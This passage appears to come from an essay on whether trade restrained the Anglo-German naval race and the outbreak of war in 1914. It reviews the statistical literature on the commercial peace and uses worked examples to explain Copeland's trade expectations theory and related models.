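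Friendlier relations could even strengthen the German case for the fleet, because Germans who credited the fleet with the improvement would not see it as a reason to build less. In early 1914 Eyre Crowe, the Foreign Office official who had written the 1907 memorandum, complained that every German from the emperor "downward to the stable boy" believed the fleet had made Britain friendlier. Crowe was a hostile source, but the emperor had drawn the same conclusion in 1912.

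### Why Germany started fewer ships

Germany started fewer capital ships after 1911, but the 1908 law had already scheduled most of that decline, so it is weak evidence of restraint. The evidence suggests that Tirpitz did not get a bigger increase in 1912 or afterwards mainly because money was limited and the army had competing demands.

Germany's naval budget roughly doubled during the peak years of the race. The imperial government depended heavily on customs duties and consumption taxes because the German states kept most direct taxes for themselves, and in 1909 conservatives in the Reichstag defeated a proposed inheritance tax. According to Maurer, the treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 over naval increases, and his successor resisted them just as firmly. Tirpitz complained in 1913 that the burden on taxpayers and the public's wish for an understanding with England were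 making the Reichstag more open to Churchill's proposed naval holiday. Trade may have contributed to that wish, but the tax burden is a more direct explanation for the pressure to limit naval spending.

The army had an even stronger claim on the money. The Balkan wars had weakened Austria-Hungary's position, Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and German generals expected to fight Russia and France together. In 1913 the Reichstag voted to add more than 100,000 men to the peacetime army and paid for much of it with a one-off levy on wealth. Germany thus shifted resources from preparing for war with Britain to preparing for war with Russia. Concern for trade cannot explain that choice, because Germany traded at least as much with Russia as with Britain.

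British building also discouraged Tirpitz. By the spring of 1914 he thought more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, and he asked instead for 150 to 200 million marks to make the existing fleet readier for war. Bethmann refused on financial and diplomatic grounds. The emperor still wanted more ships.

Trade does not appear to have softened British force planning either, though Britain's economy relied on trade even more than Germany's. The Admiralty kept to its 60 per cent standard, and its budget rose to about £51 million. When Lloyd George fought Churchill over that budget in the winter of 1913–14, he objected to its cost. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in February 1913 that he could accept a ratio of sixteen to ten, which gave both sides a clearer idea of where the race would settle. Planning became calmer as a result, but it still depended just as much on counting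 the other side's ships.

Haldane's visit to Berlin in 1906 shows how easily ministers separated trade and naval building. He told the emperor that free trade could improve relations and that there was room for both countries in the world's markets. In the same conversation he said that Britain and Germany were both growing richer, and that "if Germany built we must build."

### Bankers in July 1914

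*Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2011) points out that the highly interdependent countries of western Europe generally settled their crises without fighting, whereas the less interdependent countries of eastern Europe often did not. The First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and spread through alliances. This pattern fits the idea that trade made war less likely between Britain, France and Germany. It also fits the simpler explanation that the western powers feared one another's armed forces and had no dispute in Africa worth a major war.

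Some soldiers saw an economic reason to avoid an Anglo-German war. In 1906 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told Haldane that such a war would be long and perhaps indecisive, and that much of both countries' overseas trade would pass to the United States. But he was speaking of a war with Britain alone, and the German government entered the July 1914 crisis thinking mostly about its neighbours. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) argues that Bethmann took a calculated risk in backing Austria because he feared growing Russian power and closer co-operation between Britain and France.

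Max Warburg, a Hamburg banker, recalled that the emperor asked him in June whether it would be better to fight than to wait, and that he advised waiting because Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. Ballin went to London in July, and Business of Migration's *Albert Ballin and the First World War* dates his meeting with Churchill to the 24th. Lord Rothschild, head of the family's London bank, appealed to the emperor for peace and pressed *The Times* to soften its support for intervention. The governor of the Bank of England told Lloyd George that the City opposed entering the war. By 1 August the stock exchange had closed and the Bank's interest rate had reached 10 per cent. Angell's campaign for neutrality lasted eight days.

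These appeals had some chance of success at the time. Much of the cabinet opposed intervention until the last days of July, and Asquith noted that the City wanted to keep out at almost any cost. Ministers changed their minds because of the threat to France, Germany's demand to march through Belgium, and fear that the government would break up. Financial panic may have strengthened the case for delay, but it did not decide the outcome.

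Grey gave part of the reason in the House of Commons on 3 August. He said Britain would suffer terribly from a European war whether it fought or not, because its foreign trade would largely stop. With a powerful fleet to protect its commerce, he argued, it would suffer only a little more by joining in. Trade with Germany could restrain Britain only to the extent that Britain would lose more by fighting than by staying out, and Grey thought the difference was small. He underestimated Britain's losses from fighting, but a government that believed him had little economic reason to stay neutral once Germany, France and Russia were at war.

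## Do countries that trade more fight less?

Sir Edward Grey told the Commons in August 1914 that Britain would lose almost as much trade by staying out of the war as by joining it. Political scientists have studied thousands of pairs of countries to test whether those that trade heavily with each other are less likely to fight, a claim they call the commercial peace. On balance the evidence supports it, at least for the decades since the Second World War, but the effect is moderate and depends a lot on how researchers measure trade. Hardly any of this work deals with how many weapons countries build.

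### How trade might prevent war

The oldest argument, made by the Victorian free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden and later by Norman Angell, is that a war between trading partners would push both into less profitable markets. Suppose a government expects to gain G by using force, to lose C in lives and money, and to lose T in trade. It fights if G is greater than C + T. Trade therefore changes the decision only when G lies between C and C + T, since a smaller gain would not justify a war anyway and a larger one would justify it despite the lost trade. More trade widens this range. But a great war in Europe was always going to cost far more than Anglo-German trade was worth, so T was small compared with C.

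Trade can also give a country what it might otherwise have to conquer. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* that a country that can buy raw materials and sell its manufactured goods has less reason to want territory. Gartzke and Lupu give the example of the iron mines around Longwy and Briey in eastern France, which German firms helped finance before 1914. German industry could get French ore without Germany taking French territory, though Germany occupied the mines during the war.

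Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace*, rely less on the fear of loss. They start from the idea that governments often fight because each has misjudged how far the other will go. Threats alone do little to correct the mistake, because a government that is bluffing can make them too. But when financial markets are open, a threat of war frightens investors and brings down share prices, and a government that accepts this damage and keeps up the threat probably means it. The other side can then make a concession before fighting starts. On this account, economic ties can prevent a war even when neither government is especially anxious to protect its trade.

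Etel Solingen argues that trade also affects domestic politics, by helping exporters, bankers and their counterparts abroad form coalitions that favour openness. Businessmen such as Albert Ballin and the bankers of the City of London fit this description, although their appeals failed in July 1914. Paul Papayoanou noticed that if such groups are strong enough to hold a government back, they also make it harder for that government to convince a rival that it will resist.

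### The realist replies

Realist scholars think governments put security first because no higher authority protects them, and some doubt that trade has much effect on whether countries fight. Barry Buzan and Jack Levy have argued that governments decide whether to start a conflict mainly on military and security grounds. Harrison makes a similar argument about 1914, when a handful of people in each capital made the decision. In his account, they saw world politics as a struggle for power in which one country's gain was another's loss, and paid little attention to the mutual gains from trade.

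Other realists accept that trade matters but think it does harm. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that when one country needs the trade more, its partner can use this to coerce it. Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin argued that such vulnerability also breeds conflict. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that countries can exploit dependence, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 and China's controls on rare earth exports. British officials saw German trade in much this way when they planned a blockade.

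Cutting trade to escape this vulnerability has its own risks. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) estimates that thirty years of growing dependence on Chinese goods and markets have made a dispute with China more harmful to the United States. If the United States traded less with China, it could keep the peace with fewer diplomatic concessions. But it would also have less reason for restraint, so a dispute could become more likely to escalate.

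The political scientist James Morrow argued that if trade makes one country reluctant to fight, a rival who knows this can demand more, and the two effects may cancel out. Something like this may have happened in July 1914. Gartzke and Lupu note that German leaders assumed Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect its commerce. If so, British trade made Germany bolder, the opposite of what Angell hoped.

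Trade can also make a rival richer, and the rival may spend the money on arms. According to *Microchips and sneakers*, the calming effect of trade can fade when the weaker of two countries gets better at turning its gains from trade into military power. Germany before 1914 is a plausible example, because customs duties on its imports, including those from Britain, helped to pay for its fleet.

### Counting disputes

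Statistical studies usually compare pairs of countries, year by year, to test whether those that traded more had fewer militarised disputes. A dispute counts as militarised if a government threatens, displays or uses force. This can be as minor as seizing a fishing boat, so some researchers count only disputes in which at least one soldier died.

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, studied nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They divided each country's trade with its partner by its national income and took the lower of the two figures, because they expected the country with less to lose to be more likely to start a fight. They also allowed for distance, alliances, military strength and the pair's disputes over the previous seven years. They started with a pair of neighbouring minor powers with little trade, little democracy and few shared memberships of international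 organisations, then raised one factor at a time from a low value to a high one.

| Change to the pair | Yearly chance of a dispute with deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86% |
| Much more trade | 0.58% |
| Many more shared international organisations | 0.49% |
| One country far stronger than the other | 0.25% |
| Much more democracy | 0.12% |
| More trade, organisations and democracy together | 0.04% |

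More trade cut the risk by about a third, from one deadly dispute every 116 years to one every 172. Their book published the same year, which used a simpler method, put the reduction at 43 per cent for disputes of all kinds. In the book, more democracy cut the risk by 33 per cent, less than trade did. In the table's calculation, trade mattered much less than democracy, and its effect was the least certain of those listed.

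Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, came to a very different conclusion. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low or moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely, whether or not the two countries depended on each other equally. She found no effect of trade on whether two countries went to war, but with only 14 wars she could easily have missed a moderate one.

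Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies measure dependence. Barbieri compared trade between two countries with their total trade, whereas Oneal and Russett compared it with national income. In 1913 Austria-Hungary did 37 per cent of its trade with Germany, while Germany did 12 per cent of its trade with Britain. But Austria-Hungary traded little overall, so its trade with Germany came to about 6 per cent of its national income, against about 4.5 per cent for Germany's trade with Britain. Measuring against total trade therefore makes relatively closed economies look highly dependent. *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict* also attributes part of the difference to the choice of variable. National income is the better basis for judging how much a country would lose if the trade stopped, though figures for it before 1914 are less reliable.

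Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered Barbieri and other critics with data from 1950 to 1992 and still found that trade reduced conflict. Their evidence for earlier years is thinner. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett 1999) has trade figures for only 61 per cent of pairs of countries in 1885–1913 and 1920–38, even after estimating some missing values from neighbouring years. Dropping the estimates changed the results little, but this does not show whether including the missing pairs would have changed them.

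The harder problem is that peace also encourages trade. Merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war with their own, so trade and peace would be linked even if trade had no effect on governments. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the two effects in 2004 by estimating them together. According to Gartzke and Lupu, the three concluded that conflict was more likely to affect trade than trade was to affect conflict. They returned to the question in *Trade and Conflict* (2010), looking more closely at distance and country size. The press summary, *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010), also reports that peace lets trade flourish.

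Other researchers then re-analysed the data behind this result. Large countries and close neighbours both trade more and fight more, and once the researchers accounted for the effects of size and distance on conflict, trade again reduced it.

Oneal and Russett had also tested the direction of the effect. If trade does restrain governments, past trade should help predict disputes even after accounting for past disputes, and in their data it did. They also found that a dispute reduced trade by only about 8 per cent. This evidence is useful but not conclusive because, as Morrow pointed out, firms can see trouble coming and cut their trade in advance. A fall in trade would then come before a dispute without causing it.

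In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* (2007), Ward, Siverson and Cao criticized these studies for treating pairs of countries as separate cases. Germany's wars with Russia, France and Britain in 1914 were connected, but a standard analysis counts them as three unrelated events. Ward, Siverson and Cao allowed for such connections and tested how well the usual models predicted cases not used to fit them. They concluded that the models fitted the quirks of their data too closely, and they found no relationship between trade and conflict.

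*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer so far to the problem of cause and effect. The study covers 1962 to 2014 and uses the spread of cheap air freight, which raised trade between some countries for reasons unrelated to how well they got on. Lithuania is 14,000 kilometres from Iraq by sea but under 3,000 by direct air route, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight made little difference to them. A CSIS summary, co-written by one of the researchers, reports that a doubling of trade reduced the chance of military conflict by about 30 per cent. The study also found that governments whose countries traded more were less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between western Europe and east Asia, gave a similar result.

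Cheaper flights also carried tourists, students and business travellers, so some of the effect may come from personal contact. The estimate also depends on pairs of countries for which flying saved a long voyage. Britain and Germany, a few hundred miles apart across the North Sea, would have been much more like Germany and Norway. The finding is good evidence that trade can reduce conflict, but weak evidence of how much it did so between two neighbouring great powers in 1910.

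The type of government may matter as well. Ito, in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found that trade was associated with peace between democracies, but that the link was weak or almost absent when one country was authoritarian. Oneal and Russett similarly argued that Germany in 1914 was not democratic enough for trade to restrain it. The Reichstag could refuse new naval laws, but the emperor chose the chancellor and had the final say over war. This made trade less likely to keep Germany at peace, though the German government did back down in several crises before 1914.

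### Four readings of 1914

Many scholars treat the First World War as the great failure of the theory that trade makes war less likely. Gartzke and Lupu object that one war cannot refute a theory about probabilities, especially when critics chose the case because it ended in war. They compared crises from 1871 to 1913. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda, in the upper Nile valley, in 1898, but settled both disputes. Britain did not retaliate in 1904 when Russian warships fired on its fishing boats in the North Sea, having mistaken them for Japanese vessels. In south-eastern Europe, where countries traded much less with one another, disputes led to war in 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913.

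Their explanation of 1914 begins with these successes. Russia backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and Germany declined to support Austria-Hungary during the Balkan wars. Each retreat made the country somewhat less credible and encouraged others to expect another. A great power with a lot of trade to lose struggled to make convincing threats, so it tied itself more closely to an ally with less to lose. Serbia had already lost most of its trade with Austria-Hungary after the Austrians stopped buying its livestock in 1906. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary and Russia backed Serbia, each expecting the other to give way. On this reading, trade made the great powers reluctant to fight, but their efforts to hide this helped spread the war.

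Gartzke and Lupu also note that Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all depended heavily on trade, stayed neutral. This supports their argument only modestly, because small countries next to great powers have other good reasons to stay out of a war. They also concede that they cannot show leaders backing down because of trade. Harrison disputes the role they give to alliances. He argues that no government was trapped by its commitments, and that Germany promised Austria-Hungary far more than their treaty required. German generals expected Russia to grow stronger every year and preferred to fight sooner. Russia also fits Gartzke and Lupu's argument poorly, since it did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany and still mobilised first.

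For Britain and Germany, this reading fits the crises better than it fits the naval race. The two countries got through the Moroccan disputes of 1905 and 1911 without fighting. But L. C. F. Turner, a historian Gartzke and Lupu cite, gave three reasons for Germany's retreat in 1911, including the withdrawal of French loans and the German navy's inability to take on the French with the British behind them. A German who accepted Turner's explanation would have had as good a reason to want more battleships as to value foreign credit. The argument about alliances also explains Britain's entry less well than Russia's, because no treaty obliged Britain to fight for France or Russia.

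Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney think critics of the commercial peace should look at trade policy rather than the volume of trade. As Gartzke and Lupu summarise their work, they found that between 1865 and 1914 countries with lower tariffs were less likely to get into conflicts. They also point out that Germany and Russia were raising tariffs against each other before the war. McDonald had already explained why policy might matter more than volume, in a passage quoted in Gartzke and Lupu's 2011 draft. Tariffs protect industries and landowners who may favour war, weaken the exporters who want peace, and give a government favours to reward its supporters with. Gartzke and Lupu preferred to measure trade itself, partly because they think the pressures that push countries towards war also produce tariffs.

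This argument fits Germany well, since it had high tariffs on grain and manufactures, which Eckart Kehr thought belonged to the same political bargain as the battleships. It fits Britain, which kept to free trade, less well. Britain was slow to respond to the German programme, as one might expect from the theory, but it then built far more dreadnoughts than Germany. Free trade did not prevent a large naval budget, and Britain's reliance on imported food, which had grown under free trade, was one of the main arguments for that spending.

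David Rowe, in *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (2005), accepts that trade constrained governments and blames the war on those constraints. He argues that the growth of the world economy made it harder for governments to draw men and money into their armed forces, which weakened the military power that had deterred an attack. The British army is good evidence for this, because it relied on volunteers and could send only a small force to France at first, which gave German planners little reason to fear it. The argument fails at sea, where Britain found the money to stay ahead, and it does not fit the large expansion of the German army in 1913.

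Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan argue that differences in economic influence between the powers made diplomacy more dangerous for everyone. Countries with capital to lend could reward friends and punish rivals without mobilising troops, while those with little economic influence turned to military threats. The argument applies most clearly to Austria-Hungary and Russia. Germany is a mixed case. It was weaker than Britain and France in international finance, and it resorted to a military threat in the Agadir crisis, but it was also Europe's second-largest trading country, with plenty to offer its partners. Tirpitz wanted a fleet that would bring political influence, but he expected it to work on Britain, which had the largest navy and more economic influence than any other country.

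Of the four accounts, McDonald and Sweeney's comes closest to explaining the naval buildup, because German tariffs and naval spending had common supporters and tariff revenue helped fund the navy. The others mainly explain why crises did or did not become wars. None of the four covers leaders' expectations about future trade, which are central to Dale Copeland's theory.

### Trade and military budgets

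Two countries may avoid war because they trade, because they are heavily armed, or both, so fewer wars need not mean fewer weapons. A researcher counting wars would record Britain and Germany as at peace with each other in every year up to 1913, yet by August 1914 they had 71 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction between them. Feng and colleagues' result on rivalry is probably the most relevant statistical finding for arms planning, because the British government decided whose ships to count partly by judging which countries were rivals. But the result does not show that countries cut their forces when they stop seeing each other as rivals.

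Research on how trade affects military spending is scarce. In *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending*, Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2013) knew of only one earlier study linking the two. In that study, Daron Acemoglu and Pierre Yared (2010) argue that militarist feeling, which they measure by defence spending, isolates countries and reduces their trade.

Seitz and colleagues built a mathematical model and fitted it to data on 181 countries from 1993 to 2001. Each government first chooses how much of its national income to spend on defence. Chance events then determine what it would gain or lose by fighting each possible opponent, and it decides whether to attack. Two countries that trade heavily have more to lose and attack each other less often. Defence spending makes attacking more attractive, so when one country spends more, its opponents face a greater risk of attack and spend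 more too. When trade makes two countries safer, they spend less on defence, which leads other countries to cut their spending too.

In the model, lowering the cost of South Korean exports to North Korea until they rise by one dollar gives North Korea a gain of 16 cents and South Korea 9 cents. The rest of the world gains 72 cents from lower defence spending, of which 35 cents goes to the United States. If the model is right, most of the benefit of trade between two hostile countries goes to other countries, which can spend less on defence.

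The Korean figures depend on an assumption, however. The model treats every government as choosing the defence budget that best suits its risk of conflict. Slightly simplified, its rule for the best budget is:

m + α = k × (the sum, over all opponents, of each one's economic size × the chance of conflict with it)

Here m is defence spending as a share of national income, α is a small constant, and k measures how much a country gains from being better armed. If the chance of conflict with every opponent halves, the best budget roughly halves too. Seitz and colleagues gave k a separate value for each country in each year, so that whatever a government spent counted as its best choice. Their data on defence spending therefore could not contradict the rule. They did not test whether governments cut their budgets when trade grew.

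The model also leaves out the Admiralty's main concern, how badly a war would go. A rival's arms matter in the model only because they make an attack more likely. Seitz and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable. It may be reasonable for the 1990s, when most disputes were small, but British ministers feared that a stronger German fleet could win a war.

The formula behind the table of "best fleets" for 1909 does include that danger, and it gives a much smaller change in fleet size. Suppose British trade with Germany had doubled and, as Feng and colleagues' estimate implies, this had cut the chance of war by 30 per cent, from 10 per cent to 7. Against 13 German ships, the best British fleet would have fallen from about 24 ships to 22. The 60 per cent standard would not have allowed even this reduction, since it would have required 21 ships with or without the extra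 trade.

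## Does it matter more what countries expect of future trade?

Statistical studies of trade and war measure how much two countries traded in a given year, but a government choosing between peace and war has more reason to care about its trade over the next ten or twenty years. The political scientist Dale Copeland built his trade expectations theory on this point in a 1996 article, *Economic Interdependence and War*, and a 2015 book of the same title. He argues that heavy dependence on trade favours peace when leaders expect the trade to stay open, and war when they expect to be cut off. The theory gives a coherent reason why Germany might have turned against Britain, its biggest customer, but the evidence that German leaders expected Britain to close its markets is much weaker.

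### Dependence and expectation

Copeland starts with a country that would have a national income of 100 if it did not trade. Trade raises this to 110, because workers and machines move into the goods the country sells best. If its partner later stops trading, income falls to 85, because the country has given up making things it now needs. Most liberal writers count only the gain of 10 as what the country stands to lose, while realists worry about the drop of 15 below its income without trade. Copeland adds the two and gets a dependence of 25. The partner's income rises to 107 with trade and would fall to 95 after a break, so its dependence is 12. He expects peace between the two to depend on how the more dependent country behaves.

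These numbers come from the book and from his reply to three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), published by H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians.

Expectations then decide whether dependence is a reason for peace or for war. A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how. Open trade is worth 100 to a country, and losing it after adapting to it costs 100, both measured from the position of a country that never traded. If its leaders think trade will stay open with probability q, then:

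value of peace = q × 100 − (1 − q) × 100

They value war at minus 20, after allowing for its costs, the chance of winning and what victory would bring. The table adds a second country that gains only 10 from trade and would lose only 10 if trade broke off.

| Chance that trade stays open (q) | Peace, heavily dependent country | Peace, lightly dependent country | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 8 | −20 |
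| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.4 | −20 | −2 | −20 |
| 0.3 | −40 | −4 | −20 |

If the chance that trade continues is 0.9, the heavily dependent country has a strong reason to keep the peace. At 0.3 it does better by fighting, although its current trade is the same. The lightly dependent country never prefers war, because it would lose only 10 even if trade were certain to end. Dependence therefore makes war less likely when a country expects trade to continue and more likely when it expects a break, which could explain why studies that measure only current trade disagree.

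The result also depends heavily on how leaders value war. If they value it at minus 60, the chance of open trade has to fall below 0.2 before they prefer to fight. If they think war would be worse than a complete loss of trade, they won't prefer to fight however pessimistic they are about trade. A German leader who had foreseen the actual war of 1914–18 would have been in that position.

One of the reviewers, Patrick Shea, objected that a break in trade does not set a country back by 15 forever, because it can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland replied that its rivals may have reached 115, 120 or 130 by then, which would leave it relatively weaker if it had to fight them. He gave Japan in 1941 as an example. Its leaders knew that Japan might recover in absolute terms from the American oil embargo, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would by then have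 overtaken it in regional military power. This is a good answer for a country that expects to fight soon, though it makes the argument depend on fear of a rival as well as on trade.

Shea also pointed out that Copeland sets no limit on how far ahead leaders look. Copeland assumes for simplicity that leaders value the future as much as the present. In practice, a tariff that might come after the next election should worry a government more than one that might come in thirty years.

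### How a country can frighten its supplier

A country that doubts its future access to markets can try to secure it by taking colonies, forming a customs union or building a fleet. Its trading partner may see these steps as a threat to its own markets and supplies, and may become reluctant to help a dangerous country grow rich. If the partner then restricts trade, the first country's fears look justified and it tries harder to secure its access. Copeland calls this the trade-security dilemma. It works like the ordinary security dilemma, except that it begins with worry about trade.

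Richard Maass, another reviewer in the roundtable, thought the distinction was weaker than Copeland suggested, because the partner still fears the growth of military power. He is right about that, but the motive affects what might ease the tension. A reliable promise of open markets could reassure a government that wants a fleet only to protect its trade, but it would have done little to satisfy Tirpitz, who also wanted political concessions.

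The naval race followed part of this pattern. German officials justified the fleet as protection for trade, Britain responded with more ships and plans to blockade Germany, and those plans gave Germany more reason to worry about its imports. The missing step is the partner closing its market. Britain did not restrict German trade in peacetime, and German goods entered Britain freely while both countries built dreadnoughts.

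Copeland does not think such a spiral is inevitable. The less dependent country wants a reputation as a reliable supplier, and the more dependent one has a reason to behave well so that trade continues. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six developments that Copeland thinks can upset this balance. These include the less dependent country's alarm at the other's growth, quarrels involving third countries, the exhaustion of its own raw materials, and a legislature that rejects its government's economic policy. Before 1914, a German could have worried about British alarm at German growth and about a change of majority in Parliament.

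### Did Germany expect Britain to close its markets?

Copeland thinks expectations of future trade matter more. In the roundtable, he gives Germany between 1900 and 1914 as an example of a country that traded heavily but whose leaders had good reason to think others were preparing to cut off its trade, or had already begun to.

Parts of the British Empire did give Germany reason to worry. In 1897 Canada set out to charge British goods lower duties than foreign ones. Britain's commercial treaty with Germany prevented this, so Britain ended the treaty. Germany then withdrew its lowest duties from Canadian goods, and in 1903 Canada put an extra tax on German goods. The dispute lasted until 1910. Canada was a small market for Germany, but Germans could imagine Australia, India and Britain itself doing the same.

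In 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, the British Colonial Secretary, began a campaign for tariff reform. He wanted Britain to tax foreign food and manufactures and to charge the empire less, an arrangement known as imperial preference. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Edwardian assault on free trade*, British exporters could no longer count on steady growth, and German and American cartels threatened their markets. The imperialists who wanted a customs union took Germany as their model. German leaders discussed a customs union of their own, "Mitteleuropa", covering Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Balkans, which would supply raw materials and a captive market. A book passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019) describes this plan as a response to Russia's growth. So some people in both countries feared foreign competition and proposed remedies that would have given the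 other country something to fear.

Other markets were less open than Britain's. The United States raised its tariff in 1897, and France and Russia protected their industries too. Germany had no large empire to fall back on. 1914-1918-Online's *Imperialism* (2015) reports that elites in Germany, as in Britain, France and Italy, were convinced that only expanding countries with colonies or spheres of influence would survive. Max Weber expressed a similar view in 1897 when he predicted that power would decide each country's share of the world market.

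This shows that educated Germans worried about closed markets. It is weaker evidence that the German government expected Britain to close its market. British voters gave the free-trade Liberals a huge majority in 1906. The Conservatives fought both elections of 1910 on tariff reform and narrowly lost. In early 1913 their leader, Andrew Bonar Law, agreed to put off taxes on food, the part of the scheme that the colonies wanted most. A well-informed German would have seen a real chance of a British tariff, highest around 1910 and lower afterwards.

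A tariff would also have been much less serious than a break in trade. Chamberlain proposed duties averaging about 10 per cent on foreign manufactures, and did not propose to stop the colonies from selling wool or other raw materials to Germany. If, in the toy example, a British tariff would reduce the value of trade from 100 to 80, and German leaders thought there was an even chance of one, peace would still be worth 90. They would have come close to preferring war only if they had expected Britain to stop trading with Germany altogether.

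The dates do not fit well either. Tirpitz chose Britain as his opponent in 1897, six years before Chamberlain's campaign, and the Reichstag passed both of the original Navy Laws before the campaign began. Fear of British tariffs may have helped pass the later supplementary laws, but it cannot have been the reason for starting the fleet. Canadian preference came in the same year as Tirpitz's programme and may have influenced it, but Tirpitz based his case to the emperor on geography and on political bargaining with Britain.

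The spread of German exports across more markets suggests that foreign markets were open to German goods. Crammond, as quoted by Econbrowser, explained that Germany had no empire able to absorb its goods, so it had to look for markets in every part of the world, and that it had been "entirely successful". Germany may have spread its exports because it feared being shut out, as a defender of Copeland could say, but its success should have made its leaders less afraid by 1912 than they had been in 1900. The effort also did not make Germany's imports any less concentrated.

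The clearest official statement that Germany wanted protected markets came after the war had begun, so it is weak evidence of what Germany wanted before. On 9 September 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg approved a list of war aims that included a customs association stretching from France to Poland under German economic leadership. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer read this as a sign of Germany's prewar aims. But Britain had by then banned trade with Germany and begun to stop ships, which gave German officials a much stronger reason to want a continental market than they had in June.

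### Blockade, raw materials and Russia

Copeland's argument is stronger for raw materials than for export markets. The Royal Navy could cut off Germany's supplies of cotton, rubber and grain, whereas a foreign tariff on German steel would not have threatened them. But Britain was likely to do this only in a war. Fear of a blockade was therefore a reason for Germany to build a fleet, keep the Netherlands neutral or store grain, but not to start a war with Britain, which would have brought on the blockade at once.

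Dependence on imports could also be a reason to fight early, if a government thinks that war is coming anyway and that its need for imports is growing. The economists Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke developed this argument in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* to explain why it was Japan that attacked in 1941, and why a world war broke out in 1914 when countries were trading more than ever. In their model, a rising country needs more and more strategic imports as it industrialises, and a stronger power can blockade them. The rising country may therefore attack first, even though it is catching up. In most theories of preventive war, the leading country attacks the rising one before it becomes too strong.

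Japan in 1941 fits this explanation closely, since it depended on American oil and had just lost it. Germany in 1914 fits in part, because it needed seaborne imports. But the German generals who wanted to fight sooner pointed to the growth of Russia's army and railways, and a war against Russia and France was more likely to cause a British blockade than to prevent one.

Copeland's own account of 1914 relies heavily on German fear of Russian growth, which he had treated at length in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). Trade played some part in this fear. Germany had obtained a favourable commercial treaty from Russia in 1904, while Russia was at war with Japan. Russians resented the treaty, and by 1914 it had only a few years left to run. But Russia depended on this trade far more than Germany did, so Russian expectations ought to have mattered most, yet Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to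 risk war in July. The military explanation, that German leaders expected Russia to become too strong to defeat, accounts for this more simply.

In 1913 and 1914, talks on the Portuguese colonies and the Baghdad Railway were improving Germany's prospects for overseas trade with British consent. If expectations about trade had been driving German policy towards Britain, that policy should have softened in those years. Its tone did soften, but Tirpitz was still unwilling to accept a limit on the fleet beyond the ratio that British building had already forced on him.

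### Where do expectations come from?

Anyone using the theory to predict a war has to know what leaders expect before they act. Copeland told Shea that nobody can measure this accurately, because there are no surveys of past leaders and present ones would refuse an interview. Tariffs give a rough indication, since a country facing high ones is more likely to be pessimistic about trade. Beyond that he relies on documents. A historian who knows that a war broke out may give too much weight to gloomy remarks in the archive. German remarks from before 1914 could support almost any expectation about British trade policy.

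Snyder (2015) reviewed Copeland's book at length in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. Monteiro and Debs (2018) cite him in *An Economic Theory of War* when they object that work of this kind does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Copeland's six developments partly answer this objection, but most, such as unrest in a small country, are hard to foresee.

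Monteiro and Debs try to derive the danger from the balance of power instead. In their model, a strong country, the hegemon, can influence the terms on which a weaker challenger buys resources and sells goods, and it cannot credibly promise not to use this power. The challenger therefore expects to keep only a share of what it produces, which reflects its chance of winning a war, so it invests less than it otherwise would.

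Suppose, for illustration, that an investment of I costs I and produces output worth 20√I. Left alone, the challenger would invest 100 and produce 200, a surplus of 100. If its chance of winning a war is a half, it expects to keep only half of any extra output, so it invests 25 and produces 100, leaving the two countries a surplus of 75 to share. If its chance is a quarter, it invests about 6 and the surplus drops to about 44. Peace therefore wastes more wealth when the challenger is weaker. War becomes rational when the future waste exceeds the two countries' combined cost of fighting, which can happen even if the challenger is weak and rising.

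In the model, some countries have more reason for pessimism than others. The risk of war falls if international rules discourage the hegemon from singling out one country, or if the challenger has a large sphere of influence. Monteiro and Debs apply the theory to Germany and Japan before the Second World War. Before 1914, too, no international trade organisation bound Britain, and Germany's sphere was small, so German worries about the future had some basis even under free trade. But the theory also requires the hegemon to hold the challenger back, or at least to make the challenger expect it. German trade had grown fast with the help of London's finance and insurance, so there is little sign that British power was holding back German industry.

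### Counting Copeland's cases

Copeland tested his theory on 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved towards war or crisis, or ended a long rivalry. He judged that economic ties mattered in 30 of them. His theory explained at least part of what happened in 26. The theory that dependence alone pushes countries to seize what they need did so in 11, and the liberal theory that trade restrains governments did so in three. Some periods counted towards more than one theory.

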